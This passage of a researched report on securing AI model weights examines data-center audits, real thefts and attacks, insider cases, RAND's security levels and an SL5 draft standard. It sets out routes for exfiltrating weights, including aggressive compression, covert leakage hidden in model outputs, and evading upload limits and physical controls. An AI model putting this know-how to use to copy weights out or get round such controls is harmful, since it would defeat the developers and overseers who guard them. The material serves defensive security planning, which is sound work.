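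| Cameras | Observed them around and inside the buildings | Whether guards would notice an intruder, and how soon they would reach him |
| Access removal | Inspected tickets and access lists for a sample of leavers | Whether a former employee could talk his way in |
| Media disposal | Read the policy and inspected one example ticket | Whether a technician could walk out with a drive |

Schellman doesn't list trying to get into a building among its methods. It also warns that people can circumvent controls, so its clean opinion doesn't mean that an attack would fail.

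None of the four common standards requires a physical penetration test, in which hired testers try to get into a building without permission. PCI DSS requires penetration tests of networks and applications. FedRAMP requires them for cloud systems at the former Moderate and High levels. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 leave the choice of tests largely to the company. NIST's catalogue includes a control for physical penetration testing, CA-8(3), but NIST left it out of all its baselines, and FedRAMP left it out of the Rev5 baselines it published in 2023. An AI developer could still require such a test in a contract.

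Some companies also run their own tests. Equinix stages mock intrusions, but its description of them doesn't include the results. AWS's Security Operations Center regularly reviews threats and vulnerabilities at its data centers, though AWS doesn't say whether this includes attempted break-ins. Digital Realty's internal auditors check each site's security procedures against the company's standard procedures every year.

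Digital Realty tests its defenses against outages more realistically than its defenses against theft. It runs its generators and backup power systems under load and stages live exercises for its response teams. Schellman checked the results of annual recovery tests at a sample of sites. The report describes no comparable exercise in which someone tries to steal a server. That is understandable, because colocation customers are much more likely to suffer a power failure than a break-in, but theft is the more important risk for a developer protecting model weights.

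Break-in tests are also limited by the testers' skill and by the operator's rules, which may forbid touching live servers or threatening guards. A better-funded team might get in where the testers failed, but testers who do get in have shown a specific weakness that the operator can fix.

### What routine audits do well

Many security failures come from neglect rather than clever attacks. People forget to cancel badges, let cameras stop recording, or skip reviews when they are busy. Routine audits suit these problems. Staff who know that someone will ask for the records have a reason to do the work and keep evidence of it. If a company failed to cancel badges promptly for a fifth of its leavers, a random sample of 25 leavers would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time.

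Auditors can also repeat the same tests every year and at many sites. This lets a customer compare results from year to year, which is harder with break-in tests because each team may try something different. An outside firm also signs the opinion. AWS's *SOC FAQs* names Ernst & Young as the company's auditor, and Google Cloud's *SOC 2* page names Ernst & Young and Coalfire. The audited company normally pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient, but an auditor that overlooks obvious failures risks its reputation.

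Lapses such as failing to deactivate an old badge help spies as well as burglars, so a site that fails a routine audit probably isn't ready for a state-backed attack. Passing the audit is therefore a reasonable minimum for an AI data center, but a developer needs other evidence that the site can withstand a skilled attacker.

### Common standards and AI training sites

Auditors can test only the controls that a company has written, and standards influence which controls it writes. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, examined common standards for assumptions that fail when a data center has a single owner and a single tenant and is used to train frontier models. It considered attacks by capable states and sophisticated insiders.

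Behind its main finding, that common standards were not designed for AI training, are several gaps that affect what an auditor would check:

- **Model files:** Existing standards don't adequately cover the systems that store checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.
- **Internal traffic:** Security tools often inspect data entering or leaving a data center. In a training cluster, huge amounts of data move between the accelerators, where there may be nowhere to inspect it.
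- **Management systems:** Small controllers inside servers let administrators run the machines remotely. An attacker who compromises these systems could spread across a whole cluster.
- **Incident response:** Stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time, which complicates the decision to contain an attack.

The analysis also finds that companies lack a common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or tampering with a checkpoint. This could weaken audits that rely on a sample of security incident tickets, as Schellman's audit of Digital Realty did in part. If an AI company recorded a suspicious checkpoint copy as an ordinary storage error, the copy might never appear among the incidents its auditor samples.

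The gap analysis compares standards with a type of site, so it doesn't show that any particular data center is insecure. It also partly supports the auditors' case, since it describes many existing controls as "foundational". It focuses on sites with one owner and one tenant, which leaves out colocation, where carve-outs make assurance harder. It also leaves out sites that run finished models for users, though those sites hold weights too.

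Schellman also audited Civilized Discourse Construction Kit, the company behind the online forum service Discourse, which hosts its servers with Equinix, Hurricane Electric and AWS. The company's *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System* (2026) includes a similar warning from Schellman that criteria designed for one purpose may produce information unsuitable for another. The same criteria, including CC6.4, can apply to a forum's servers and to an AI developer's.

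Until there is a standard for AI data centers, the gap analysis recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, isolating management networks, and preparing response plans for the theft of weights. An auditor could check much of this with ordinary methods, such as comparing the list of people who can reach checkpoint storage with the list of people who need to. But to test a promise that guards will reach an AI hall within four minutes, someone would have to set off an unannounced alarm and time them.

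## Thefts, break-ins and attacks on data centers

Routine audits don't include attempts to break in, so the best public evidence of how data center security holds up comes from real attacks. Few cases come with much detail, and most involve damage or stolen equipment rather than stolen data. These are some of the better-documented ones:

| Layer that failed or was bypassed | Incident | Loss |
|---|---|---|
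| Everything on the ground | Drone strikes on AWS in the UAE and Bahrain, 2026 | Damaged buildings and power, service outages |
| None; the FBI arrested the plotter first | Plot to bomb an AWS site in Virginia, 2021 | None |
| Custody during shipping and storage | Thefts of AI hardware, 2024 to 2026 | New equipment |
| Wall and on-site staff | Robbery of a Chicago colocation site, 2007 | At least 20 servers |
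| Identity check at the entrance | Robbery of a London data center, 2007 | Computer equipment |
| Site security, with a guard among the suspects | Burglaries in Iceland, 2017 to 2018 | About 600 servers |
| Removal of old permissions | Sabotage at California's grid operator, 2007 | Power to a data center |
| Limits on trusted staff | Theft of Google's AI trade secrets, convicted 2026 | Confidential files |

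### The March 2026 drone strikes on AWS

On March 1, 2026, drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone strike damaged a data center in Bahrain. DefenseScoop described the strikes as part of Iran's retaliation for a joint US-Israeli military operation. Iran said through a state-controlled news agency that it had targeted the Bahrain site to learn how such centers supported its enemies' military and intelligence work.

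AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit a data center in the UAE and caused sparks and fire, according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* shows that AWS did not attribute the damage to drones until the afternoon of March 2, US Pacific time.

The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and cut power to AWS's equipment. In some places, water used to put out fires did further damage. Businesses, banks and government bodies lost services they relied on, according to The National (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a long recovery because of the physical damage and was urging affected customers to activate their disaster recovery plans.

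Fences, badge readers and guards couldn't have prevented these attacks, because the drones flew over them. Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that a data center can do very little to protect itself from bombs dropped by fighter jets. Governments usually handle air defense, so a company can mainly choose where to build and how far apart to keep copies of its data. The drones hit two sites in the UAE, so a customer whose backup was at another site in the same country could have lost both copies. According to the same article, companies have also had few real opportunities to practice moving their work to another site.

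The strikes were attacks on availability, but a damaged building is also easier to steal from. Doors and cameras may have no power, walls may have holes, and firefighters and repair crews need to get in quickly. An operator needs a plan for guarding or destroying its drives after an attack. Encrypted drives would still be hard to read, and servers lose the unencrypted weights in their accelerators' memory when the power goes out.

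### The 2021 plot to bomb an AWS site in Virginia

Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old from Texas, planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn, Virginia, with plastic explosives. According to the US Justice Department, he hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet" and believed the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used the servers there.

A member of the public contacted the FBI in January 2021 about alarming posts Pendley had made on a militia website. Pendley then described his plan in encrypted messages to an FBI informant. He sent the informant a list of data center addresses and a hand-drawn map with routes in and out of the site. The informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives supplier. In April, Pendley picked up what he thought were bombs, and agents arrested him after he put the fake devices in his car. He pleaded guilty and received a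 ten-year prison sentence.

AWS's secrecy about its locations didn't keep Pendley from choosing a target. He never reached Amazon's fence with a bomb, so the case doesn't show whether the site's barriers would have stopped him. He was unusually easy to catch because he discussed the plan with strangers.

The FBI has since increased its contact with data center owners about physical and digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government. Some hostility is now local as well as ideological. In 2026, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center in the city.

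### AI hardware stolen on the way to the data center

News reports in October 2026 put thefts of AI data center equipment at more than $100 million since June, a figure that comes from NBC News. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, attributes it to NBC's interviews with technology executives and investigators, and adds that the equipment was stolen in transit. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* also credits NBC. Its headline gives the total as "hundreds of millions", but the article gives only the figure of over $100 million.

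The estimate is plausible, because a few very large thefts make up much of it. Wilkins and Tom's Hardware describe individual losses of $38 million, $13 million, $13 million and $10 million, a total of $74 million, though they don't date all of these thefts to June or later. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* that Overhaul, a supply chain risk company, has counted more than $150 million in lost AI cargo since it began tracking such thefts. The estimate and Overhaul's total may well count different things. If they used the same definitions, a large share of all the losses Overhaul has recorded would have come in about five months.

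Figures for all cargo are much larger and easy to confuse with these. CargoNet, a cargo theft database run by the data company Verisk, estimated losses of $304.6 million in the second quarter of 2026 across all goods, including copper and seafood. Verisk (2026) found that thefts fell by 26% from a year earlier while losses more than doubled. In the third quarter, CargoNet recorded 19 thefts worth at least $1 million each, up from nine a year earlier, and many involved electronics or data center materials, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026).

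Verisk reports that cargo thieves often break into a company's email account, which can reveal what is being shipped and let them change the delivery instructions. Expensive computer equipment is also commonly shipped as ordinary freight, without extra security.

Some shipments have escorts, but these don't always prevent theft. An unmarked police car was following a trailer of server equipment to a hyperscale campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, when another driver rammed the police car. Investigators found the trailer a few days later without its $13 million cargo. Thieves used the same method on a load bound for Texas, and someone also manipulated its GPS tracker. In both cases the escort was close enough to detect the attack immediately, but the collision kept it from responding.

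Other thieves pose as the delivery company. About a quarter of the incidents CargoNet recorded in the third quarter were "fictitious pickups", in which criminals use deception to collect a shipment. *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware* (Bild, 2026) describes a truck that collected six pallets in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas, but never arrived. The truck had the expected company's logo on it, so nobody at the pickup had an obvious reason to be suspicious.

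Warehouses are another weak point and were the most common location for cargo theft in CargoNet's third-quarter figures. In December 2024, thieves took Nvidia chips worth more than $7 million from a California warehouse, one day before they were due to be delivered to the server maker Supermicro. The chips were not yet in a working server, though a headline can make a warehouse theft look like a data center burglary.

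| Where the theft happened | Example | Could the equipment hold model weights? |
|---|---|---|
| On the road | $13 million of server equipment bound for Georgia | No, if it was new |
| In a warehouse | $7 million of Nvidia chips in California | No |
| In a working data center | About 600 bitcoin servers in Iceland | Not these, but AI servers could |

The thieves seem to want hardware they can resell, but a truckload could also help someone who already has stolen weights to run them. In *The New Front Line*, Kleyman (2026) puts the price of an Nvidia system with eight accelerators at roughly half a million dollars. At that price, a $10 million load would contain about 160 accelerators, more than enough to run a model the size of Kimi K3.

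For a developer, tampering during shipping is more worrying than theft, because nobody has a reason to check servers that arrive on time. Investigators traced the Oakland truck through several long stops in California, but only because the cargo had disappeared. Developers should at least treat recovered equipment, and any delivery with an unexplained delay, as suspect until someone has inspected it.

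### Break-ins at working data centers

In October 2007, masked intruders used a power saw to cut through the walls of the web hosting company C I Host's Chicago colocation site. They attacked the night manager with a stun gun and took at least 20 servers belonging to the company and its customers. The Register reported that it was at least the fourth such intrusion since 2005. The site had reinforced walls, but the one employee on duty couldn't stop a violent group. C I Host should also have known the site's weaknesses after the earlier break-ins.

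Two months later, robbers dressed as police officers got into a Verizon Business data center in London, tied up the staff and stole computer equipment. Strong doors made little difference because the staff believed they were letting in the police. Staff can reduce this risk by calling the police station before they open the door, although that is hard to insist on when officers claim to be responding to an emergency.

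The largest theft by number of machines was in Iceland, where burglars stole about 600 bitcoin-mining servers in a series of raids in late 2017 and early 2018. Uptime Institute's *Physical Security* says the burglars wanted to use the servers to set up their own mine. Police arrested 11 people, including a security guard, the Associated Press reported in 2018.

None of these companies was a hyperscaler, and two of the three cases are almost 20 years old, so the cases are poor evidence of how likely a break-in is at a modern Google or Microsoft site. But they show that thieves have used force, disguise and possibly inside help to steal equipment worth far less than a rack of AI accelerators. In each case the thieves took hardware, which made the loss obvious.

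### Insiders

Insiders have less need to force their way in or disguise themselves. In April 2007, Lonnie Denison, a contract computer administrator, entered a data center of California's electricity grid operator and pressed the emergency power button. According to prosecutors, he had already lost his computer access after a dispute at work, but his card still had permission to open the door. The shutdown cut the operator off from the electricity trading market for about two hours.

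Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had legitimate access to confidential information about the chips and software in the company's AI data centers, so he didn't have to enter a server floor to steal it. He copied it to his personal account over many months while secretly working with technology companies in China. A US jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

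Ding did get around one physical control. According to the indictment, he had a colleague scan his badge at the entrance to a Google office so that he would appear to be at work when he was in China. An iris scan would have made this much harder. But the badge scan only hid where he was, and stricter entry checks wouldn't have stopped him from copying files over the network.

Uptime Institute also mentions court cases against people who damaged data centers from the inside, without naming them. One operator it interviewed, a large transportation company, listed a "trusted insider" as its biggest risk, even though it had not had a serious incident in five years.

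### What the surveys measured

The most widely quoted figure for attempted break-ins is that about one in five data centers experienced one over five years. It appears in Uptime Institute's *Physical Security*, which dates from 2019, and comes from a 2017 survey of about 50 of the institute's members. They reported:

| Event in the previous five years | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the site | 10 | 2 |
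| Breach of infrastructure outside the facility | 4 | 2 |

Ten attempts among 50 members means one in five reported an attempt only if no member reported more than one. The members weren't a random sample of data centers, since they had joined a group for companies that care about keeping data centers running. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

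The figure also doesn't separate spies from trespassers. Uptime describes one data center where local residents used the grounds as a shortcut, and some climbed the fence until the operator made it higher. In 2019, Uptime interviewed seven operators, who mostly reported people breaking policies. In a separate, informal online poll, 25% of respondents said they had seen some kind of unwanted activity.

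By 2019, Uptime had also collected reports of abnormal incidents for nearly 20 years without recording an outage caused by malicious action. This was evidence that sabotage was rare, although it predated the drone strikes by seven years. It is much weaker evidence that theft was rare, because a spy copying data would try not to cause an outage.

A newer survey comes from AFCOM, an association of data center professionals. In its 2026 report, 61% of respondents ranked human threats, internal or external, among their top concerns, compared with 58% for ransomware. Kleyman writes that human threats ranked highest for the first time in ten years. Bloomberg Government later reported that more than half of the respondents had called human threats the "biggest" risk. This is a stronger claim than Kleyman's, and the two percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of respondents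 who each named a single biggest risk.

Kleyman doesn't give the number of respondents. If there were 200, the usual margin of error on the 61% would be about seven percentage points, so the lead over ransomware might mean very little. The category is also so broad that it could include a bribed technician, a burglar and a careless contractor, who call for different defenses.

Opinion surveys measure what people worry about, not how often it happens. Concern can rise because of news coverage, a sales campaign or a real attack, and it can stay low at a site where thefts go unnoticed. AFCOM's finding that 84% of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the past one to two years is more useful because it concerns something they did, though it doesn't show whether the changes worked. The most common changes included better surveillance, stricter vetting of vendors and contractors,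 and stronger perimeters.

### Why many incidents never become public

Incidents are more likely to become public when the victim can't hide them. AWS's customers could see that its services were down in March 2026. A missing truck leads to an insurance claim and usually a police report. But a guard who catches someone testing a side door at night may report it only to his employer. Even a violent robbery can take time to become public. C I Host's customers told The Register that the company took several days to admit the 2007 break-in.

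US data center operators must disclose some incidents. Bloomberg Government notes that more than 50 state breach notification laws, or federal rules such as those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can apply. But the state laws mainly protect personal information, which does not include model weights, and the SEC's rule covers cybersecurity incidents that a listed company considers material to its investors. Both will seldom require an operator to disclose a physical intrusion in which nothing was taken.

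Operators also have reasons not to disclose incidents when the law doesn't require it. Publicity could drive away customers and show the next attacker what worked, and police may want to keep an investigation secret. As a result, outsiders can't calculate how often defenses fail. Two reported break-ins at a company could be the only attempts in a decade or the only successes among hundreds of attempts. Uptime Institute wrote in 2019 that it couldn't estimate how much damage physical incidents caused and knew of no research that could.

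### Thefts of model weights

None of the cases above involved the theft of model weights from a data center. The best-known leaks involved weights that had already left the developer's control. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French AI company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Both leakers made the weights public, but a state that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep them secret.

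A covert theft of weights becomes public only if the developer detects it and someone discloses it. If a developer detected 20% of covert thefts and half of those became public (both numbers are invented), the public would hear about one theft in ten. If three such thefts had occurred independently, there would still be a 73% chance that none was public.

The lack of disclosed thefts should therefore change an outsider's estimate only slightly. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that one theft had occurred should lower that estimate to about 28%. If developers detected and disclosed 90% of thefts, it would fall to about 4%.

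Reported cases are better evidence of which attacks are possible than of which are common. Developers could test their own monitoring to show whether a lack of reported thefts is good evidence that none occurred. A tester with a technician's access could try to copy a harmless file the size of a model from a working rack, and the developer could publish how often anyone noticed.

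## Why model weights differ from ordinary customer data

The argument that frontier model weights need stronger protection than ordinary customer data has four premises:

- One fairly small file contains most of a model's value.
- A thief who copies it once can keep using it.
- The likely thieves include states.
- The owner doesn't bear the full cost of a theft.

All four are at least partly true, but most also apply to some bank, health or government records. The size of the file also makes weights easier to protect in one respect, because sending them out over a slow connection takes a thief a long time.

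### What a stolen copy is worth

Training a frontier model takes expensive chips, huge amounts of data and a lot of research. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model costs far less, under half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words a model processes) by RAND's estimate. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief would still need suitable AI chips and the model's architecture, or basic structure, but RAND thinks the weights might be enough to infer the architecture.

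Training methods are valuable too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds later, so it may be worth more than any single model. But methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can leak one in conversation. Nobody can memorize a frontier model's weights, so they are the asset that physical security can do most to protect.

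A developer can't cancel a stolen copy of its weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card number. The thief can run the model on his own machines, where the developer can't monitor or block him, and can retrain it to remove its safety restrictions. Some customer data, such as a patient's medical history, also can't be canceled or changed after a leak.

Weights also lose value as newer models appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls to an eighth in two years, so a rival who waits can train an equivalent model much more cheaply.

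Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's study of model weights, replied to this objection in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He thinks a theft could still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. He is more worried about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, which a newer model doesn't prevent. The point about misuse is more convincing, although a theft matters less once anyone can download a model with the same dangerous abilities.

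### Who might try to steal it

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities (OCs), according to the resources they can put into one operation:

| Capacity | Staff | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
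| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, including specialists in spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

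An OC4 operation's budget is about an eighth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4, so stealing a model could be much cheaper for a state than training its own. RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out more than 100 operations of this size each year.

RAND also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Five categories are mainly digital, such as running unauthorized code or using stolen passwords. The others are access to hard-to-reach data or networks, supply chain attacks, human intelligence (which includes bribery and planted employees) and unauthorized physical access. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation would be to succeed by each route. Their estimates for the seven physical routes were:

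| Physical route | OC1 and OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive systems | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Planting a portable device | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Reaching devices in other locations | Up to 20% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Evading physical access controls | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Defeating hardware's physical protection | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
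| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

These are rough averages of opinions from 2024, and the experts disagreed more about physical attacks than about hacking. An attack counts as a success if it completes one useful step, which may not be enough to get the weights. OC3 attackers probably do much better at direct access than at evading access controls because the group includes insiders, who already have permission to enter.

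Ordinary data center norms seem designed to stop OC2 attackers, with some protection against OC3. This is an inference from the security measures themselves, because the common audit standards don't define attackers by staff or budget. RAND's benchmark for stopping OC2 attackers calls for guarded data centers, entry only for authorized people, and visitor logs, which is close to what those standards require. Biometric gates and metal detectors go further and should stop some OC3 attackers. But a 100-person team with a year to prepare could study the guards' routine, recruit a technician and build a device for the servers it expects to find.

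Nevo is especially worried about insiders. He doubts that any AI company has 50 employees who its chief executive is at least 98% sure wouldn't steal the weights. Even if each of the 50 had a 98% chance of not stealing them, the chance that none would is only a little over a third, assuming their decisions are independent. Nevo gives no data for the 98% figure, but a state can offer bribes or make threats that a company's ordinary background checks wouldn't predict.

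State interest doesn't by itself set model weights apart from other valuable data. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, names China and Russia as likely attackers, but states steal ordinary data too. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service planted hidden access in the systems of 18,000 organizations. The hackers then chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the US Treasury, according to Rodriguez and Harris's interview.

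### Who pays for a theft

IAPS argues that companies are likely to underinvest in security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach, which can include harm to national security and to their competitors. Nevo adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A security measure costs $20 million a year and reduces the annual chance of theft by one percentage point. The developer has no financial reason to buy it, because it saves the developer an average of only $10 million a year, even though it saves society as a whole, including the developer, $100 million a year, well above its cost.

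Neither IAPS nor Nevo measures the actual gap between a developer's loss from stolen weights and the harm to everyone else. Ordinary customer data has a similar gap, since patients suffer when a hospital's records leak, but it could be much larger for a model that would help someone build a weapon. In a rented building, the landlord's liability may in turn be tiny compared with the developer's loss. A developer can pay the landlord for better protection, but it has little financial reason to pay for protecting everyone else.

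### How long a theft over the network would take

Weights have to leave a data center either physically or through its internet connection, as Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out. An illustrative model with two trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the transfer time:

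| Speed available to the thief | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed to one bit per parameter (0.25 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 23 days |

A thief could copy the full file onto a single drive in about 2.2 hours at 250 megabytes a second, then carry the drive out.

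A large file is hard to steal over the network only if the developer limits outgoing traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way. The limit must still let users receive their answers, but text compresses well, so the limit can be fairly strict. In 2025, Anthropic listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among its measures for protecting weights against non-state attackers.

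Thieves can also compress model weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to just over one bit per parameter, then briefly retrained it. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though that model had much less retraining. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress better, but they didn't fully test how well a large model worked after compression.

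They also modeled a slow, hidden theft of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. The attacker controls 200,000 user accounts and hides the weights in a tenth of the data the model sends to those accounts. If the model sends only text, the attacker gets 4.8 billion bits a day. The theft would take more than 16 years, or about 188 days if the attacker compressed the weights 32-fold. At the paper's assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection, the compressed theft would succeed 83% of the time, compared with 15% at a 1% daily chance.

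The type of service matters just as much. If each user also received an image and half an hour of audio a day, the attacker could take even the uncompressed weights in about six days. A developer that wants a strict limit may therefore have to run audio and video models on separate servers.

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker can't plug in a USB drive. An attacker who can plug one in can bypass limits on outgoing traffic, so stricter limits make physical access relatively more valuable. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gives a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to get past a data center's physical security. That figure is a rough guess from a writer who says he isn't a security expert.

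He also sketches a building to go with the limits, with thick concrete walls and a single entrance. Staff would work in groups and watch each other. Guards would search everyone on the way out, and equipment would never leave. Microsoft, by contrast, may erase a failed drive and return it to the manufacturer.

### How encryption and splitting change this

A thief who pulls out one drive may get only an encrypted fragment of the model. Splitting a file over many drives protects weights better than it protects customer records, because a tenth of a model's weights probably wouldn't work as a model, whereas any part of a customer database can expose the customers listed in it.

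Large models are also split across several accelerators while they run. Suppose a thief needs parts from eight servers and has a 90% chance of copying each part undetected. If the chances are independent, he copies all eight undetected 43% of the time. In practice, a method that works on one server will probably work on the others, so his chances may be higher.

Encryption and splitting protect much less against someone who can control a running system, because its software decrypts and reassembles the pieces. A thief with physical access might therefore do better to attach a device to a working machine than to remove a drive.

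Developers could also keep changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo this for one layer of a small model, but recovering the whole model seemed much harder.

### More copies, more places to steal from

Keeping copies at several sites protects availability but can weaken confidentiality. Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of losing its copy in a disaster and a 1% chance of a thief stealing it, and that all these events are independent:

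| Sites with a copy | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 9.6% |

A second copy is clearly worthwhile for most customers, and for an AI developer that would have to repeat an expensive training run if it lost its only copy. After two or three sites, though, extra copies barely reduce the risk of loss, while the risk of theft keeps rising. That risk may rise faster than the table suggests, because thieves can choose the weakest site. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate route to theft, and its experts estimated that OC4 and OC5 attackers would have a better than 80% chance of succeeding this way.

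Developers make many of their copies of model weights to serve users, and these copies can't stay encrypted with the key stored elsewhere, as backups can. Another copy in the same hall adds less risk than one at a new site, because a thief still has to get past the same guards and doors. A developer could therefore run its most capable model at only a few well-protected sites, though distant users might get slower answers and an outage at one site would affect more users.

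### Comparing weights with bank and government data

A hyperscaler's security isn't necessarily adequate for model weights just because it already protects bank, health and government data, some of which states also want. The SolarWinds hackers got into government departments and large companies, so a customer's importance doesn't prove that its protection is adequate against a state. They got in through software, however, which means the case is not evidence about physical security. The US government also requires specially constructed rooms for its most sensitive classified information, rather than relying on ordinary commercial security.

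Hacking may also be easier than getting into the building. RAND's experts gave OC4 attackers a better than 80% chance of deceiving staff or exploiting newly discovered software flaws, compared with a 40% to 60% chance of evading physical access controls. A developer with weak network security should probably fix that before spending more on physical security.

However, most of the experts' estimates assume a target with only basic security. Once a developer has fixed its software and limited outgoing traffic, hacking becomes harder and physical access becomes more attractive to attackers. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because such a large file is hard to move secretly. That advantage disappears if a technician can copy the file onto a drive and walk out with it.

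## What the model weight security frameworks require, compared with hyperscaler practice

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security sets out five levels of protection and lists measures for each. A draft standard from March 2026 gives specific rules for walls, doors, alarms and racks at the highest level. Both go well beyond the common audit standards. Data center companies publish enough about their buildings to allow a partial comparison with these requirements.

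### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. The benchmark for each level is RAND's estimate of the minimum measures needed, and it includes the measures of all lower levels.

| Level | Should stop | Main physical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Storage mainly with standard cloud providers, whose buildings have guards |
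| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guarded buildings that admit only authorized people; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines; searches for intruders (for example, hourly) and hidden devices (for example, monthly); break-in tests |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A separate room; guards and electronic checks on every route; no phones, laptops or USB sticks nearby; a record of every entry |
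| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards; supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections; protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive classified information |

RAND says an ordinary cloud data center satisfies SL2's rule on guards and authorized entry. That doesn't put the developer at SL2 overall, because strong physical security doesn't make up for weak passwords or an unprotected copy elsewhere. SL2 also doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

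SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. A technician can hide a device during a genuine repair, so guards have to search for hidden devices as well as intruders. RAND also calls for the AI developer or a high-end security firm to handle physical security, rather than the building's owner, so a colocation tenant that relies on the landlord's guards does not meet this requirement. How the requirement applies to a developer renting servers from AWS is less clear, because AWS may own the building but also specializes in running secure ones. For weights in the cloud, RAND calls for a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud rather than standard AWS.

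At SL4, no one or two people can reach the hardware holding the weights without further approval, so bribing two technicians isn't enough to gain access. The hardware can't share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall that borders an untrusted space. Staff must remove its Wi-Fi modules and fill unused USB ports with epoxy. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this much isolation, though a "more boutique service" might.

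RAND also counts layers of defense differently from data center companies. It calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Several of Google's six layers depend on the same decision about whom to admit, so one wrong approval could get someone past more than one layer.

### How later work has changed SL5

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND meant its benchmarks as a rough guide for security teams and expected to correct them.

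The most detailed revision so far is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that includes security engineers from AI developers and staff from colocation companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

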